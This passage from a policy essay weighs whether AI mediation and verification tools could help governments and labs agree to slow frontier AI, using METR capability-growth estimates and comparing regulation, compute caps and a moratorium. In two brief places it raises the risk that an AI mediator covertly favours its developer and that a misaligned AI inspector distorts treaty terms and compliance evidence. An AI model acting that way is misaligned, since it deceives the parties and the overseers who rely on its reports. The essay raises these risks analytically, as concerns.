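Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that AI tools can still speed up medical research, and that almost everyone would get the remaining benefits later. The exceptions include seriously ill people, who may die before then.

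A compromise could reduce the loss by exempting narrow medical systems from any limit. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, used only a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so a cap on computation could easily exempt such systems. If the exemption brought the cure forward from ten years to seven, the ill person's chance under restraint would rise from 19 to 32 percent. This person would still prefer the race, which offers a 40 percent chance.

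### Whether demand for the tools would fund the race

Successful cooperation tools would bring AI companies more money and attention. 80,000 Hours thinks this effect is very small compared with the billions of dollars already going into more capable AI, and recommends starting with lower-risk tools such as fact-checkers. It is probably right about the money, but a small project is also likely to have a small effect on restraint, so the relative size of the two effects matters. A project can improve its net effect by using older or open models, which bring the leading developers little or no revenue.

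The political effect might be larger. A company whose AI helped settle a famous dispute would have a good argument against limits on its next model, even if that AI was an older model.

### Whether good mediators need more capable AI

The strategy would be self-defeating if it depended on the models it was meant to delay. Forethought lists six technologies, roughly in order of how achievable they are with current AI.

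| Use | What seems possible now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a group reach a decision | Collecting views and drafting proposals | Protection against members who lie or plant instructions |
| Negotiating on people's behalf | Experiments with low stakes | Strong security, and delegates that serve their users' real interests instead of pleasing them |
| Settling disputes under a contract | Basic versions of reading the terms, gathering documents and explaining a ruling | Good judgement in important cases, proof of neutrality, recognition by courts |
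| Introducing people who could help each other | Early versions of the matching | Privacy that doesn't also shelter criminals |
| Checking an institution's public claims against its records | Reasonably reliable comparison | Very few false alarms, and legal access to the records |
| Checking that rivals keep a deal | Prototypes and perhaps some audits | Very high reliability against people who try to deceive the system |

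More capable models would help with some of these gaps, especially those in judgement and reliability. But they wouldn't make a court enforce an AI's ruling, give an oversight body the right to see internal records, or persuade China to trust American chips. Much of the remaining work is in security, law and trust, so it could continue during a pause in frontier development.

Douglas also argues that uses requiring nearly everyone to have an assistant could probably run on something like Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. The uses that might need stronger AI, such as international negotiation and oversight of AI companies, involve far fewer people. So a slowdown could stop the general release of stronger models but allow a few supervised ones for diplomacy. However, somebody would still have to build them, and a model that could outperform a government's best negotiators would probably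 be dangerous if others got hold of it.

A commenter on Douglas's essay expects the largest gains only after AI surpasses the best human experts at negotiation and politics, but worries that it would be hard to show that such a system wasn't subtly helping its developer. This concern grows as the system improves, because people are less able to check the reasoning of a mediator that negotiates better than they do.

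The trials give some reason to think current models are enough for the simpler uses. Every model in them has since been surpassed, including GPT-5, which helped groups choose the best job candidate. Special training can also make up for a weaker model, as it did for the Habermas Machine. Current models would probably draft and summarise better than the ones in the trials. They might also steer people more effectively, so the trials' safety results are less likely to hold for them than the results on usefulness.

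Some obstacles to cooperation don't depend on how capable the mediator is. The theorems of Myerson and Satterthwaite and of Fey and Ramsay apply to any mediator that can't check what the parties report. More capable AI would help only if it could verify claims or provide new evidence, and both depend heavily on access to records and hardware.

Cooperation tools also depend on alignment, which is harder to avoid. Douglas hopes that coordination could let humanity put off the alignment problem, but Forethought says we don't yet know how to make AI delegates serve a person's deeper interests. If AI delegates negotiated treaties and AI inspectors checked compliance, a misaligned model could distort both the agreement and the evidence that people were keeping it. Even if society could postpone aligning a superintelligence, it would need to make its AI mediators trustworthy before relying on them.

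### How much AI changes while people adopt the tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with the task horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months it has grown by a factor of

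2^(t / 3.6)

If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year effort to get governments to adopt a tool (24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings). At METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling, it would grow about elevenfold.

| Time until people use the tool | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
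|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 35 times |

Two years is not a pessimistic assumption. Warren County needed more than a year to turn its online consultation into recommendations, and California passed its law on Engaged California about 19 months after the first consultation opened. Neither had to persuade a rival to take part, and Forethought expects diplomats to adopt the tools more slowly than businesses.

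The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A doubling time 10 percent longer or shorter would make the two-year factor about 67 or 170, respectively. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that equals only about four months of progress at the current pace.

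Whether the trend will continue is less clear. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about ten times a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate still works out at ten times a year. The pace could even increase, because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect inside the company. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge the estimate.

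A hundredfold longer horizon also doesn't make AI a hundred times as useful at everything. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on the benchmark, the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon has also grown more slowly, which would make the deadline for the cooperation tools later still.

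The AI skills that speed up AI research may improve faster than the skills that might help people agree to slow it down. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in some of METR's tests of judgement, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mediation looks more like these tasks than like programming, because a computer can't check whether a compromise is wise.

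This favours starting adoption early, with imperfect tools. A ministry that has already agreed on how to use an AI mediator, who may see its records and who audits it can switch to a newer model much faster than it could start from nothing. Douglas also suggests testing weaker versions first to prepare for stronger ones. At the current pace, though, a yearly audit would be about three doublings out of date by the next one.

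### Regulation, limits, a moratorium and alignment research

The most common argument for building tools first is that it needs nobody's permission. 80,000 Hours points out that slowing AI down requires the agreement of officials or companies, while anyone can build a new tool and will probably face less opposition. But using the tools still requires consent. For example, a mediator between rivals can't do anything until both sides agree to it.

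The table compares the main options. The timings are rough estimates.

| Approach | How soon it could affect rivals | Whose consent it needs | Pressure it relieves | What cooperation tools could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation tools | Local uses now, use between rivals unknown | Nobody's to build, both sides' to use | Fear of rivals who also want restraint, and problems caused by poor cooperation | |
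| National regulation | Months to years | One country's government | Competition at home | Better public consultation, but no enforcement |
| Negotiated limits on computing power | Probably years | At least the United States and China | Fear of foreign rivals, some commercial pressure | Help with finding terms and checking compliance |
| Moratorium | Years, or much less after a crisis | The same governments, and any others that could catch up | Fear of rivals, but not the demand for cures | The same help, and some of the benefits people would otherwise lose |
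| Alignment research | Already under way | Nobody's | None directly | Little, though both need trustworthy models |

Regulation has the advantage of binding companies that don't want to cooperate. Amodei released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models in June 2026. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that "a DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American office that issues driving licences) would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China (Fortune, 2026). The queues are manageable with enough staff. The disadvantage is real if China doesn't adopt similar rules, so national regulation can relieve the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic much better than the one between the United States and China.

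Companies could also agree among themselves on a pace for AI development, but antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Amodei wants the government to grant waivers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Huamani and Chan report that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. They also quote Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. An AI mediator that privately helped these companies reach deals would strengthen his objection unless it published the terms.

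Amodei ranks four kinds of agreement between governments by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next is testing before release, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and then a general slowdown or pause. Cooperation tools could help now with the first two, where much of the work is agreeing on definitions and procedures.

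Amodei argues that a speed limit would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a country with a six-month lead has a task horizon about three times as long as its rival's. If both sides then slowed to doubling every 7.2 months, the leader would stay three times ahead, and its lead would grow to a year. But China could do the same calculation and conclude that the limit would lock in its disadvantage. A mediator would have to find something to offer in return, such as access to chips or to the leader's models.

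*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact doesn't require trust, only shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A mediator could help the two sides define the warning signs before anyone knew which side would trigger one first. The brakes would still need verification, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary coordination is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

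A moratorium requires the most cooperation. According to Philstar (2026), Anthropic said in June that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai also describes the proposal as a collective pause that would need both the United States and China. Both sides therefore understand this condition well, so a mediator has less to explain.

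A crisis could change how these options rank. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Governments might then have weeks to agree on rules they had avoided for years. Cooperation tools could be most valuable in preparing for that moment, by drafting agreements and recording what each side would accept if the others did too. This preparation doesn't require anyone to want restraint today, though governments may be reluctant to write down concessions they hope never to make.

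Alignment research addresses the danger of the race, not the pressure behind it, and could even increase that pressure. In the earlier payoff example, a developer who put the chance of disaster at 40 percent would hold back if it trusted its rival, while one who put it at 10 percent would race regardless. Better alignment methods could lower a developer's estimate from 40 percent to 10 and so lead it to race. The world might still be safer overall, because each race would be less likely to end badly. But reassuring alignment results could remove the shared fear that a mediator would need, so governments that want to limit the race have a reason to negotiate before that fear fades.
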